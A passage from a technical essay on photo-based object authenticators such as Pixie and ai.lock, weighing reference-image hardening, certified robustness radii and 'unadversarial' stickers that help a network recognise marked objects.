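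Hardening depends on the queries coming from the altered picture. On a platform they do, because both honest users and attackers download the hardened copy. In Pixie or ai.lock, however, each query is a new photograph of the unaltered object. Altering only the stored reference could make it less similar to the genuine queries, and nobody appears to have tested whether the benefit would outweigh this loss of similarity. The matcher would also need the reference image itself, or a stock of hashes from noisy copies, whereas ai.lock was designed to avoid storing the picture.

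New photographs are also likely to have smaller certified radii. They differ from the reference in angle, framing and light, so fewer of the noisy comparisons will match. If only 90% match, the radius at DualShield's noise level falls to 0.128, and at 50% or less a match cannot be certified.

Sometimes a designer can alter the physical object. *Unadversarial Examples* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) describes stickers and surface patterns designed to help a network recognise an object. A sticker covering 5% of the picture raised accuracy on distorted ImageNet images by 31.7 percentage points on average. In a simulation, a landing pad with such a pattern helped a drone land more reliably in bad weather.

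The same approach might help an authenticator recognise a door sign or a machine part whose owner can mark it before enrolment. It suits secret objects less well, because a conspicuous sticker could reveal which object the user photographed. The stickers also make objects of one type easier to recognise as that type, whereas an authenticator has to tell one person's watch from another's. If many users had the same sticker, the network might represent their objects more similarly, which could increase false accepts.
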